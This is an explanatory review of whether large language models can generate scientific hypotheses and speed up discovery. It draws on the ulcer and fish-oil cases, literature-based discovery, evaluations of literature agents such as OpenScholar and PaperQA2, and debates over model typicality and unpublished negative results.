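# Whether language models can generate scientific hypotheses and speed up discovery

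## What a hypothesis is and where one comes from

Automated hypothesis generation means using computers to propose scientific claims that nobody has yet established and that an observation or experiment could disprove. In the 1960s, researchers at Stanford began work on DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of molecules from chemical measurements. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson formed a medical hypothesis by connecting two sets of papers that nobody had linked before. In the 2000s, a laboratory robot named Adam formed hypotheses about yeast genes and ran experiments to test them. Large language models, the systems behind current chatbots, have revived the idea on a far larger scale. Scientists already use them to find, read and summarise papers. Whether the models can also propose new hypotheses that turn out to be true is a separate question, as is whether such hypotheses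 speed up discovery.

### The discovery cycle

Research runs in a loop. A question leads to a hypothesis, the hypothesis to an experiment, and the analysis of the results to a revised hypothesis to test. These steps are easy to see in the discovery that a bacterium causes most stomach ulcers. The Nobel Assembly (2005) described the history of that discovery when it awarded Barry Marshall and Robin Warren the prize in medicine for it.

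In 1982 doctors mainly blamed stress and lifestyle for peptic ulcers, which are sores in the lining of the stomach or of the duodenum just below it. Ulcers healed when drugs reduced the production of stomach acid, but they often came back. Warren, a pathologist, saw small curved bacteria in the lower stomach of about half the patients whose tissue samples he examined, and the tissue near the bacteria was always inflamed. To investigate this puzzle, he and Marshall studied samples from 100 patients. After several attempts they grew the unknown species, later named *Helicobacter pylori*, and they found it in almost every patient with an ulcer or an inflamed stomach. They then proposed that the bacterium helped to cause the disease. They and other researchers tested this hypothesis in treatment studies, and patients were cured only when the treatment wiped out the bacteria.

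Researchers kept revising the hypothesis after that. About half of all humans carry *H. pylori*, but only 10 to 15% of carriers ever get an ulcer, so infection alone cannot explain the disease. The revised hypothesis adds the location and severity of the inflammation, and probably the strain of the bacterium and the patient's genes. It also gives stomach acid a new role. Inflammation in the lower stomach makes the uninfected upper part produce more acid, which damages the duodenum.

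Literature review stops at the last claim that some published source supports, and hypothesis generation starts with the first claim that goes beyond all the sources. A thorough review of ulcers written in 1982 would have listed stress, lifestyle, acid and the awkward fact that ulcers came back. Hypothesis generation started with the claim that a bacterium causes them. A reader can easily misjudge where one ends and the other begins. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, a survey of machines that do science, warns that a language model may restate a known idea as a novel one. A reader who hasn't met the idea before will mistake it for a discovery.

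Philosophers use the word abduction for inferring a hypothesis that would, if true, explain an observation. In logical notation, the requirement is T ∧ H ⊨ O, meaning that accepted theory T and hypothesis H together entail observation O. Abduction does not prove the hypothesis, because other hypotheses may entail the same observation. "The bacterium inflames the stomach" would explain why Warren found the bacteria and the inflammation together, but so would "bacteria settle more easily in a stomach that is already inflamed". Telling the two explanations apart requires a test for which they predict different results, and eradicating the bacteria was such a test.

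Machines could do this kind of reasoning before language models existed, within narrow limits. King's group built Adam, the yeast robot, whose software stored background biology and rival hypotheses as logical statements, chose experiments to distinguish between the hypotheses, and updated the probability of each as results came in. Adam worked because yeast genetics is a small and highly structured field, and because people had written the relevant knowledge in a form a program could use.

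### Four kinds of statement

The ulcer story contains four kinds of statement that discussions of AI and science often run together.

| Kind of statement | In the ulcer case | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of known findings | Acid-reducing drugs heal ulcers, but the ulcers often return | Published papers that report it |
| Correlation | Almost all ulcer patients carry the bacterium | Measurements in which two things occur together |
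| Causal hypothesis | The bacterium causes ulcers | Its fit with existing knowledge, and nothing more until someone tests it |
| Tested finding | Wiping out the bacterium cures the disease | An intervention that could have failed |

A program that searches data for patterns might well have found the correlation in Warren and Marshall's samples. It could also have used the bacterium to predict accurately who had an ulcer, even if the bacterium had been harmless. King therefore distinguishes hypotheses that describe a regularity or forecast an outcome from causal ones, which specify what an intervention would do, and from mechanistic ones, which name the parts and processes that produce the effect. The account of excess acid reaching the duodenum is mechanistic. When someone reports that an AI system has "discovered" a link between a gene and a disease, the claim could belong in any row of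 the table, and each row requires different evidence.

### What makes a hypothesis good

A good hypothesis is novel, plausible, testable and worth testing. It is novel if nobody has already proposed it, and plausible if it doesn't contradict well-supported knowledge. King sets a stricter standard for testability than the usual one. The hypothesis and its competitors must lead to different observations, and scientists must be able to make those observations ethically, safely and at a reasonable cost. Whether a hypothesis is worth testing depends on how much difference the answer would make.

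These aims conflict because the further a hypothesis departs from current knowledge, the more interesting it becomes and, other things being equal, the less likely it is to be right. In an essay for the OECD on drawing new knowledge from published papers, Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues give the example that if the steroid dexamethasone helps patients with COVID-19, similar steroids may help too. That is quite likely to be true, but it would surprise nobody in the field. The idea that a bacterium causes ulcers contradicted medical opinion in 1982, and a strict filter for plausibility might have rejected it. King proposes keeping a portfolio of safe, incremental ideas alongside a few improbable ones that would matter a great deal if true.

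The trade-off complicates judging a machine by its hit rate, the share of tested hypotheses that pass. A system can raise that rate by proposing only safe candidates, such as more steroids, so a high rate means little unless one also knows how surprising the hypotheses were to people in the field. Surprise is harder to score, and Smalheiser and colleagues, who wanted an automatic measure of "interestingness" to rank candidates, noted that no dataset existed from which to build one.

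### Language models, agents and multimodal data

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values. Developers train it on huge amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, then train it further to follow instructions. A network that predicts scientific text well has learned much of what the text is about, across more fields than any person could read. King considers this breadth the chief strength of language models for proposing hypotheses, because they can combine distant literatures and translate between the vocabularies of different disciplines. He traces their chief weakness to the same training, which favours probable text but does not require it to be true. Training on more scientific text does not remove the problem. Galactica, a 2022 model trained on about 48 million papers and other reference materials, produced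 authoritative-sounding falsehoods and invented references, and its developers soon withdrew the public demonstration.

Developers can reduce such errors in a literature summary by having the model retrieve and cite real papers, so that readers can check each claim against its source. But no paper contains a new hypothesis, so until someone tests it, readers can judge it only by how well it fits what is already known.

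An agent is a language model that works in steps towards a goal, using tools. Given a research question, it may split the question into smaller tasks, search a database, write and run code, inspect the output and change its plan. In a multi-agent system, several agents take different roles and pass work to one another. For instance, one proposes hypotheses, another criticises them and a third checks whether anyone has published them before.

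Multimodal data are data of several kinds studied together, such as gene sequences, cell measurements, images and clinical records. Warren and Marshall used such data on a modest scale, and saw the pattern only when they compared stained tissue under a microscope, bacterial cultures and the patients' diagnoses. Scientific papers are also multimodal, since much of their evidence is in figures, tables and supplementary files that the text never fully describes.

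### Swanson's fish oil

Swanson's 1986 hypothesis about Raynaud's syndrome is the standard example of a discovery made from the literature alone. Swanson was a mathematician and information scientist with no medical training. Raynaud's syndrome is a disorder in which the blood supply to the fingers and other extremities shuts down, typically in the cold.

*EpiphaNet*, a paper on a later discovery tool, retraces the two steps of Swanson's search. Swanson first looked through the literature on Raynaud's and found a few reports that patients had unusually viscous blood and red cells that did not deform easily. This led him to search the wider literature on these properties of blood for papers whose titles did not mention Raynaud's, where he learned that fish oil in the diet made blood less viscous and red cells more flexible. Different researchers had written about each link, and no paper had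 connected them. Swanson combined the two findings into the hypothesis that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

The general pattern is called A-B-C. If one paper links A to B and another links B to C, then a link between A and C is a candidate hypothesis, unless someone has already proposed it. Here A is fish oil, B is the state of the blood and C is Raynaud's syndrome. This work grew into a field called literature-based discovery. Its researchers distinguish an open search, which starts from one term and looks for unknown partners, from a closed search, which starts from a suspected pair and looks for the terms that connect them. The distinction affects how much credit the search deserves for the hypothesis, because in a closed search a person has already guessed the link.

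The second link was weaker than the first. Fish oil changes the blood, which is a claim about what an intervention does, but the finding that Raynaud's patients have viscous blood is only a correlation. Swanson's conclusion required viscous blood to be a cause of the disease, and it could instead be a consequence or accompany the disease without causing it. The papers did not settle this, so the result was a hypothesis rather than a literature synthesis.

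A clinical test soon followed, reported in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College randomly assigned 32 patients to take twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, and neither patients nor assessors knew which. They cooled the patients' hands and timed how long blood flow in a finger took to stop. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 minutes at the start to 46.5 minutes after six weeks. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, the form that occurs without another disease behind it, the researchers could no longer provoke an attack in five of eleven who took fish oil, compared with one of nine who took olive oil. Patients with secondary Raynaud's, which accompanies another illness, did not benefit.

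In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, a letter to the journal that had published his method, Swanson (1989) presented the trial as support for his approach. The trial supports the hypothesis only modestly, because the groups were small, the main differences only just reached statistical significance, and the outcome was a laboratory cold test. It also leaves open whether B explains the link between A and C. The researchers expected fish oil to work because, among other effects, it helps blood vessels respond when blood runs short. When the bioinformatician Jonathan Wren searched for papers on the pair fifteen years later, he found only five: three about text mining, the Albany trial, and one that reported no significant effect in patients whose Raynaud's came with a particular blood disorder.

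### Too many links

Swanson later proposed other links, including one between magnesium deficiency and migraine, and other groups adopted the method. Smalheiser and colleagues count roughly 25 specific hypotheses from the main groups in the field, and experiments have confirmed some of them. That is a small number for several decades of work, even though there was no shortage of candidates.

Wren (2004) measured this problem in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, using 12.9 million records from MEDLINE, the main database of medical abstracts. He found 112,805 terms and about 10.9 million direct links, counting two terms as linked whenever one record mentioned both. The links are very unevenly spread, and "blood" alone appeared in 17.5% of all records. Almost any term is linked to a hub like this, and through it to nearly everything else, so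 applying the A-B-C rule to a single disease returns most of the database.

Everything therefore depends on ranking. The simplest way is to count how many intermediate terms A and C share, which pushes vague entries such as "blood" and "females" to the top. Wren tried a better score. For two terms that appear together in records, it divides the observed frequency by the frequency that chance would produce:

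MIM(A, B) = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

Two terms that each occur in 10% of records should occur together by chance in 1% of them. If they do, the score is 1, and a higher score means that they occur together more often than chance predicts. For an indirect link, Wren took the lower of the two scores on each path from A through B to C, reasoning that a path is only as strong as its weaker link, and averaged over all the paths. This was far better than counting at placing well-established links near the top, but worse on Swanson's discoveries. In a search starting from Raynaud's, fish oil ranked 1,025th by counting and 1,512th by the new score. In one starting from migraine, magnesium ranked 166th by counting and 458th by the new score.

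Those ranks are not quite a fair test of the method. Wren's lists mixed known links with inferred ones, and he says Swanson had not used an open search. A knowledgeable reader could also rule out many of the entries immediately. But even if only one in ten of the entries ranked above fish oil by simple counting deserved a trial the size of the one in Albany, working down the list to fish oil would have taken more than 3,000 patients for one disease.

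Swanson and his collaborator Neil Smalheiser knew that shared vocabulary could produce spurious links. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* (Bekhuis, 2006) describes the filters in their search program, Arrowsmith: a hand-made list of several thousand words to ignore, a cutoff based on word frequency, and the option to keep only terms of a chosen category, such as dietary factors. Each filter relied on human judgement, and an expert still had to read what was left. Language models now do part of that reading. In *SKiM-GPT* (Freeman, Millikin and colleagues, 2025), they score candidate links against the abstracts they came from.

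## How well models review the literature, and how scientists use them

To judge a link between two findings, a model must find the right papers and read them correctly. Ordinary literature reviews test these skills and provide the baseline for the harder task of generating hypotheses.

### How a literature agent works

Language models review the literature badly from memory. In *OpenScholar*, Asai, He and colleagues (2024) asked several models to answer research questions and list their references, then checked whether the papers existed. OpenAI's GPT-4o invented 79% of its references in computer science and 95% in biomedicine. Even when the models cited real papers, the abstracts mostly did not support the statements they were cited for.

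Having the model retrieve real papers and write from them is called retrieval-augmented generation. OpenScholar, a system from the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and several partners, produces an answer in six steps:

1. Before anyone asks a question, the developers cut 45 million open-access papers into blocks of 250 words. Software turns each block into a list of numbers, chosen so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
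2. When a question arrives, the software converts it in the same way and picks the 100 closest passages. It adds results from a keyword search and a web search.
3. A second, slower model reads the question alongside each passage and scores its relevance. Only the best few passages go forward, with at most three from any one paper.
4. The language model drafts an answer from those passages and marks which passage supports which statement.
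5. The model writes up to three criticisms of its draft, such as a missing topic, searches again if necessary, and revises.
6. The model looks for statements that need a citation and lack one, and attaches a passage that supports them.

The second ranking greatly improves citations. When the team removed it from the version built on a small model, the citation score fell from 47.9 to 28.2 out of 100, while the score for correct content fell by less than two points. A model can evidently get the subject right and still cite the wrong passage.

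PaperQA2, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, leaves more decisions to the model. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent with four tools, which search for papers, gather evidence from them, follow citations between papers, and write the answer. The agent chooses which tool to use next, so it can try new keywords after a poor search. A version that ran the steps in a fixed order was significantly less accurate. When the agent gathers evidence, a model summarises each passage in relation to the question, which keeps irrelevant text away from the model that writes the answer. For each question, PaperQA2 used about 14 papers and cost $1 to $3.

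### Tests against experts

FutureHouse wrote LitQA2, a test of 248 multiple-choice biology questions, to compare the agent with people. Each question is about an obscure finding that appears in the body of one recent paper but not in its abstract. The human participants held a doctorate in biology or a related science, or were studying for one. They had about a week, could use any online tool and their institutions' journal subscriptions, and received pay that depended on how well they did.

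PaperQA2 answered 66.0% of the questions correctly and the people 67.7%, a difference that could easily be chance. But the agent gave roughly half as many wrong answers, because it passed more often. It replied that it had too little information on about 22% of the questions, whereas the people passed on only about 8%, judging by their scores. When the agent did give an answer, it was right 85.2% of the time, against 73.8% for the people. FutureHouse had tuned the agent on part of this test, but its accuracy was about the same on 101 questions written after most of the tuning.

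The same team had the agent write encyclopedia articles on 240 human genes. Experts then graded 375 statements from these articles and the matching Wikipedia entries without knowing which was which. The cited source failed to support 13.5% of the agent's statements and 24.9% of Wikipedia's. But Wikipedia is not a specialist review, and an error rate of about one in seven is too high to use the agent's articles unchecked.

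LitQA2 tests whether a system can find one buried fact. A review has to combine many papers, so Asai and colleagues collected 108 questions in computer science, physics and biomedicine to test that skill. Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers wrote answers, spending nearly an hour on each. Sixteen experts, most of whom had written answers to other questions, then compared the human answers with the models'. They preferred OpenScholar's answer 51% of the time when the system ran on a small model and 70% of the time when it ran on GPT-4o. They preferred the answer from GPT-4o without the library only 32% of the time. *Nature* has since accepted the work, as Ai2 reported in *Now in Nature* (2026).

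The judges liked OpenScholar's answers mainly because they covered more material. They were at least twice as long as the human answers, so the team shortened 50 of the GPT-4o version's answers to about the same length as the human ones. Experts still rated the shortened answers as good as or better than the human ones in 75% of cases.

The judges' preferences are a weak check on accuracy, however. They spent about five minutes on each comparison, and Asai and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may have attended more to the writing than to the facts. On these same questions, the judges' favourite version, which won 70% of its comparisons, had a citation score of 37.5 out of 100, lower than the 42.8 of the version that won 51%. The score combines how many statements have adequate support with how many citations are relevant. It is strict, because it counts a sentence as unsupported even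 if the next sentence has the right reference, and Asai and colleagues report that human experts cited no more accurately. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of testing methods, treats preference and citation correctness as separate measures.

Another FutureHouse experiment shows how much the way experts are asked can affect the result. The team used PaperQA2 to search 93 biology papers for claims that other papers contradict, and it flagged an average of 2.3 per paper. Experts who saw PaperQA2's reasoning agreed with 70% of the flags they checked. Other experts, who did not see the reasoning, judged a mixture of flagged and unflagged claims from the same passages. They agreed with PaperQA2 on only 60% of the claims, but with one another on about 75%. A tool that finds contradictions would be useful because they are a natural starting point for new hypotheses, but PaperQA2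 seems to flag more of them than specialists do.

Models have improved since these studies, so tests have had to become harder. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer systems come close to the maximum score, or beat people, on several parts of the older collection to which LitQA2 belongs. The replacement collection includes 168 literature questions without answer choices. Across all its tasks, which include laboratory work as well as reading, models' accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on the old collection. Expert labels are also becoming a less adequate standard for judging models. *DeepFact* (2026) warns that experts make mistakes when they label the correct answers, so a test can mark a model's correct answer as wrong.

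### What the agents miss

Finding the papers is usually the weak point. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares several models on biology tasks. All of them scored below human experts except on literature questions, where access to PaperQA2 raised their scores sharply. The library in that test already contained every paper the questions were about, so the search was much easier than an agent's search of the whole literature would be.

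*TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gave seven commercial research agents the topics of 72 highly cited survey articles about language models and counted how many of the experts' chosen papers the agents found. The best agent, running OpenAI's o3 model, found 21%, or about 11 of the 53 papers chosen for a typical survey. Even the most precise agent retrieved mostly papers that the experts had not cited. In a later test of three newer agents, the share found reached 25%, mainly because the agents listed more papers.

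These figures somewhat understate the agents' performance because they measure it against one team's selection, and another team of experts would have chosen differently. But such differences are unlikely to explain a gap this large. Subscription barriers can't explain much of it either, since most research on language models is free to read.

*SciExplore* (2026) found that the research agents from OpenAI and Google beat models with simpler search tools on every kind of task. But when asked to assemble a table from many sources, each agent recovered only about 30% of the entries the table should have contained.

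In many other fields, paywalls make the problem worse. OpenScholar reads only open-access papers in full and at best the abstracts of the rest, while a university scientist can usually read both in full. Gong, Bang and Shin (2026), in *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, call this the "paywall blind spot". An agent may miss evidence against an idea because the journal charges for access, and its answer will look just as complete.

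Gong and colleagues also gathered evidence on systematic reviews, the exhaustive reviews that guide medical practice. The studies they cover appeared between 2023 and May 2025, so the models are older than those scientists use now. The models did well at the mechanical parts of a review. One system cut the number of abstracts that people had to screen by 40% while keeping more than 90% of the relevant studies. A single model copied data out of papers with about 80% accuracy, and accuracy rose to 94% when two different models agreed. But some of the errors were dangerous. In one study, 5.2% of the extracted data were results that the model had made up. GPT-4 picked up 75% of the relevant data in English articles but only 36% in articles in other languages.

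The models did worst at judging how far to trust a study. Researchers measure agreement on such judgements with kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. When models and human reviewers rated the overall risk that a clinical trial's design had biased its result, kappa between them ranged from 0.16 to 0.43. These judgements often depend on noticing what a paper omits, such as what happened to patients who dropped out. Laurent and colleagues have added 150 questions on this skill to their collection, each asking why a panel of experts excluded a particular study from a review.

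This weakness matters for hypothesis generation because a model that gives poor studies the same weight as good ones will build hypotheses on both. Swanson's fish-oil hypothesis, for example, could be no more reliable than the few reports of viscous blood it was based on.

### What scientists ask the models to do

Usage records show most directly what researchers want from these tools. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) released 258,935 queries that people typed into Asta, Ai2's research assistant, between February and August 2025. Asta has two parts, one that finds papers and one that writes a referenced report. The researchers had a language model sort 30,000 of the queries by purpose.

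Most people were exploring a broad topic or asking for an explanation of a concept, and short keyword queries such as "GLP-1 and diabetes" were the most common kind, even among experienced users. But many users asked for things a search engine could not provide. Some pasted in paragraphs of their own drafts, asked for a methods section, or wanted help finding gaps in the research. Queries to the report writer averaged 37 words, compared with five for Semantic Scholar, Ai2's ordinary academic search engine. Users also asked for ideas more often than on Semantic Scholar, and computer scientists were the most likely to do so and historians the least likely.

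Counting only the requests that Haddad and colleagues label "ideation" can miss requests for hypotheses and can include other kinds of request. One of their "ideation" examples asks for a cheap way to make rapid antigen tests, which is an engineering problem. The example closest to hypothesis generation is under "data interpretation", where a user asks why bacteria lacking a certain gene provoked a stronger immune response than normal ones. The user had an unexplained observation and wanted a hypothesis to account for it, as Warren did when he saw bacteria in inflamed stomachs.

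Surveys can include people who never use a particular tool. Gong and colleagues cite surveys of mental health researchers in which 69.5% had used language models, but fewer than 15% used them for complex analytical work such as data analysis or study design. These figures cover only one field and will soon be out of date because use of the models is spreading quickly. Still, they are consistent with the Asta records, in which requests for reading and explanation far outnumber more demanding ones.

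Neither surveys nor usage logs measure how much scientists benefit from these tools. In a survey, a researcher who tried a chatbot once and one who uses it every day may both say they have used it, and people enthusiastic about AI may be more likely to respond. Respondents can report that a tool felt faster, but they usually don't know how long the task would have taken without it or which errors they missed. Logs don't depend on memory, but Asta's cover only people who agreed to share their data, some of them evidently students writing essays, and a literature tool attracts literature questions. Logs also end when the user closes the window, so they don't show whether an idea led to an experiment.

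Anthropic announced Claude Science, a version of its Claude agent that connects to scientific databases and software, on June 30, 2026. Mackenzie, in *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*, interviewed three scientists who had used it. Jerome Lecoq of the Allen Institute in Seattle used it mainly for literature reviews. It assembled them much faster than people could and recorded where each fact came from, but he still had to check for mistakes. He also found that it could not reach paywalled papers and had to be told to consider the quality of a study, and he thought human reviewers were better at connecting distant ideas.

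Stephen Francis, who studies the genetics of brain tumours at the University of California, San Francisco, came closer to using Claude Science for hypotheses. It searched obscure databases for evidence bearing on his team's genetic findings, then proposed next analyses, with references. Its list very often included the three he already had in mind, plus a couple he had not thought of. Some of its ideas led nowhere, but he said his team got through the dead ends much faster. All three scientists planned to keep using the tool. But Anthropic had given Francis and Lecoq early access, and neither account compares the work with the same work done without the tool. Francis's account also doesn't show whether the extra suggestions were any good, which would require results from the analyses.

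### From reviewing papers to judging hypotheses

SKiM-GPT, the program that has a language model read the results of a Swanson-style search, falls between the two activities. The user supplies, for example, a disease and lists of genes and drugs that might be linked to it. The program searches PubMed abstracts for A-B-C chains, using a statistical test to decide which pairs of terms count as linked. It then inserts the terms from each chain into a sentence the user wrote, such as "this drug treats breast cancer through its effect on this gene".

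A small language model then discards abstracts unrelated to the hypothesis. This is necessary because a search for the gene AHR also returns papers that use "AHR" to mean "adjusted hazard ratio". A large language model reads the remaining abstracts and scores the hypothesis from −2 (strongly refuted) to +2 (strongly supported), giving its reasons and listing the abstracts it relied on.

Freeman and colleagues compared these scores with those of four experts on 14 hypotheses about drugs, genes and diseases. Agreement was high, with a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, of 0.84. The program's typical score fell on the same side as the experts' for all 14 hypotheses. The experts took more than eight hours each, on average, to read the 159 abstracts, while the program took about 14 minutes and cost $8.62 in fees.

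All four experts co-wrote the paper, and two of them had chosen the hypotheses, so the comparison was not fully independent. More importantly, the experts and the program both scored the hypotheses on how well the abstracts supported them. Their agreement shows that the program reads abstracts much as a biologist does, which is a reviewing skill, but it doesn't show that the hypotheses with high scores are true.

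A second test has a similar limit. The team searched for drugs that treat breast cancer through particular genes and took the 20 chains with the strongest statistics. SKiM-GPT sorted 19 of them correctly, accepting 16 real treatment links and rejecting three false ones. In the remaining case it found no relevant abstracts, because the gene's abbreviation, SLN, also stands for "sentinel lymph node". The strongest statistics belong to well-studied pairs, such as the drug olaparib and the gene BRCA1, so the program was recognising treatments that doctors already knew about. A new hypothesis would have far less text written about it.

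Freeman and colleagues also tested whether the model was using the abstracts or its memory. Without abstracts, it gave approved breast cancer drugs top marks for helping patients. When the team gave it fake abstracts reporting that the same drugs did not work, it gave top marks to the hypothesis that they were ineffective. This is good evidence that the model follows the text it receives, as a reviewing tool should, but it also means that a wrong or fraudulent paper can make the score wrong. Published research is also skewed because researchers seldom publish negative results. Freeman and colleagues expect this to distort scores most when a hypothesis has few abstracts behind it.

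## Arguments about what models can propose and how much time they can save

SKiM-GPT scores hypotheses that a search program has assembled. Researchers disagree more about whether a language model can produce good hypotheses of its own, and much of the dispute concerns how developers train the models and what is missing from the scientific record.

Two works from 2026 take opposing positions. King, who built the yeast robot Adam, argues that machines can already perform the separate parts of science and that the remaining problem is to join them. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, accept that agents built on language models are useful partners for scientists, but argue that autonomous discovery in the natural sciences will require different training, not just larger models and better surrounding software. They exempt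 mathematics from this argument.

### Recombining what people already know

Many discoveries combine ideas that already exist. Zhang, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing the Scientific Method with Large Language Models*, compare a language model to a database of existing knowledge that a scientist can question without learning each field's terminology. Swanson had to notice that papers on Raynaud's syndrome and papers on fish oil described the same properties of blood, and a model trained on both literatures has an advantage in finding such a connection.

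Bisht and colleagues concede that language models can connect separate fields. They compare this to Claude Shannon's founding of information theory in 1948, which combined probability theory with electrical engineering.

A mathematical result from 2026 supports the argument. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the maximum grows only very slightly faster than *n*. King reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by constructing, for infinitely many values of *n*, sets of points with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed number greater than zero. However small δ is, this exceeds the conjectured maximum once *n* is large enough. The construction used deep results from algebraic number theory, whose connection to the problem experts had missed.

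Recombination, like Swanson's method, produces far too many candidates. The terms in Wren's study form about 6.4 billion pairs. Fewer than 0.2% had ever appeared together in a record, and most of the rest are surely meaningless. King warns that a model with broad knowledge can draw a superficially attractive analogy between almost any two concepts. He would keep an analogy only if it carries over a structure of relations, rather than a shared word, and predicts something scientists can check.

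Recombination is also limited to concepts that somebody has already invented. Some theories become simple only after someone introduces a new concept, as the theory of heredity did with the gene. King thinks language models are very good at proposing names and definitions for new concepts, but a concept is scientifically useful only if it leads to correct predictions. *The future of fundamental science led by generative closed-loop artificial intelligence* suggests that larger models are starting to explore hypotheses too intricate or alien for human reasoning, but acknowledges that AI still represents knowledge in ways biased towards human concepts. The unit-distance result doesn't settle whether models can go beyond existing concepts, because people had already developed the number theory it used.

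### Unsupported statements as guesses

Language models tend to produce statements that no source supports. This is a fault in a literature review, but it might help in generating hypotheses, which have to go beyond their sources. As an encouraging example from biology, King cites ESM3, a model of protein sequences, structures and functions, which generated a working fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the nearest known one.

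This argument holds for only some unsupported statements. A mechanism that a model invents for a disease may turn out to be real. But the same answer can also cite an invented paper reporting viscous blood in patients. That citation is a false statement about past research, and any hypothesis that relies on it loses its support.

Lack of support doesn't make even a real conjecture more credible. False guesses vastly outnumber true ones, so guessing is useful only when something can remove the false ones with little effort. Zhang and colleagues treat hallucination as a fault and describe ways to contain it. In one experiment, a language model proposed rules to explain a visual puzzle and wrote them as computer programs. Running the programs on the puzzle's examples eliminated rules that gave wrong answers. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, found improved constructions for a long-studied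 problem in combinatorics by pairing a language model with an automatic evaluator that rejected invalid proposals. King considers this pairing the important part of the work.

### The pull towards the typical answer

Training favours probable text, so Bisht and colleagues infer that a model trained on the published literature will start from a field's consensus and seldom propose anything that contradicts it. They give the example of Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 observed a diffraction pattern that the accepted theory of crystals ruled out. Other scientists were hostile for years, and he received a Nobel Prize in 2011. They argue that a statistical model would probably have discarded the observation.

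Later stages of training may strengthen this tendency. Developers usually adjust a model towards answers that human raters prefer, a process called preference optimisation. Bisht and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 in which this process made a model's outputs less varied. If raters favour familiar ideas, the model proposes unusual hypotheses even less often.

A second agent that criticises and ranks ideas can't recover one that the first agent never produced. Suppose a model would propose a certain unusual hypothesis once in 1,000 attempts. The chance that it appears in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10%. If further training makes the hypothesis a hundred times rarer, the chance falls to about 0.1%, and even a perfect critic would almost never be able to choose it.

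Bisht and colleagues looked for signs of such narrowing in an experiment they call the hypothesis hivemind. They tested 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI on 102 papers, 50 on AI for materials science and 52 from the journal *PLOS Biology*. In one task, the models read a summary of a paper's experiments and had to work out the hypothesis behind them. In the other, they read the whole paper and proposed a new hypothesis that extended it. Each model did both tasks ten times for each paper, which produced 24,480 hypotheses.

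The researchers turned each hypothesis into a list of numbers, as OpenScholar does with passages, and measured how similar the lists were. A similarity of 1 means that two lists point in the same direction. New hypotheses about the same materials paper had an average similarity of 0.72 when they came from one model and 0.64 when they came from different companies' models. For biology papers, the averages were 0.76 and 0.69. Hypotheses about different papers were much less similar, at 0.39 for materials and 0.30 for biology.

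They also estimated how many distinct ideas each set of ten hypotheses contained, using a score from 1 (all ten identical) to 10 (nothing in common). Ten answers from one model scored 2.9 in materials science and 2.6 in biology. One answer from each of ten models scored only 3.6 and 3.1, while ten hypotheses about ten different papers scored 6.5 and 7.4.

This is good evidence that consulting several models adds little variety when they all get the same request, but weaker evidence about why. Bisht and colleagues did not test versions of the models from before preference optimisation, so the similarity could instead come from shared training text or from the task. The instructions asked for a single sentence based on a gap or open question identified in the paper, which would push any reader towards the same few gaps. No human scientists did the task for comparison, and ten specialists reading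 the same paper might also have given similar answers.

One reply to the typicality argument is that scientists are conservative too, since careers reward safe projects. Bisht and colleagues answer that models should be compared with science as a whole, where rivals criticise and repeat one another's work, and that a second model provides less of this correction if it reasons like the first. King also expects models trained on similar text to share the same errors, and would build in variety by combining systems with different data, assumptions and search methods. Zhang and colleagues describe a simpler measure, in which software shows the model existing papers close to its idea and prompts it for something less similar.

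Typicality also depends on the field. The effect of fish oil on blood was an ordinary fact to the people who studied it, and Swanson's new idea was to apply it to Raynaud's. A model can therefore suggest something novel by giving a typical answer from another discipline. The unit-distance result contradicted a conjecture that had stood for decades, so training on the consensus evidently doesn't prevent a model from contradicting it. But in mathematics a proof can overturn the consensus immediately, whereas Shechtman had to wait for other scientists to accept his finding.

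### Experiments that nobody published

Suppose twenty laboratories test a treatment that does nothing, and each has a 5% chance of a false positive. On average, one laboratory will get a positive result. If only that laboratory publishes, the literature will contain one paper in favour of the treatment and none against it. A model that reads every paper will still be misled, however carefully it reads.

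The choice of training data can greatly affect how well models predict chemical reactions. Bisht and colleagues describe work from 2022 in which models trained on tens of thousands of published reactions predicted outcomes with average errors of 15% or more, while models trained on systematically varied experiments had errors of about 5%. When the researchers skewed the training data towards successes, as journals do, the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes fell from 0.78 to 0.49. In another project, a model trained on one laboratory's archive of failed syntheses was better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new compounds.

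Learning from failures can improve a model's predictions when successes are scarce. In a 2025 study, a model trained on 22 successful reactions and 748 artificial examples of failure reached 58.6% accuracy, compared with 54.9% for one trained on the successes alone. With 220 successes, the model trained on successes alone was more accurate. These models predicted the outcomes of reactions, which is a narrower task than proposing hypotheses, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But the scarcity of failures in the literature may be one reason why language models seldom propose null hypotheses, which are claims that there is no effect.

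People can partly fix the problem of missing data. Bisht and colleagues propose a public register in which AI systems would record every hypothesis before testing it, so that failures would remain visible. Software could do this automatically, whereas human researchers often resent the extra work. Practical knowledge is harder to collect, because experienced chemists often can't explain how they know which published recipes need undocumented adjustments or which measurements look too clean to be right.

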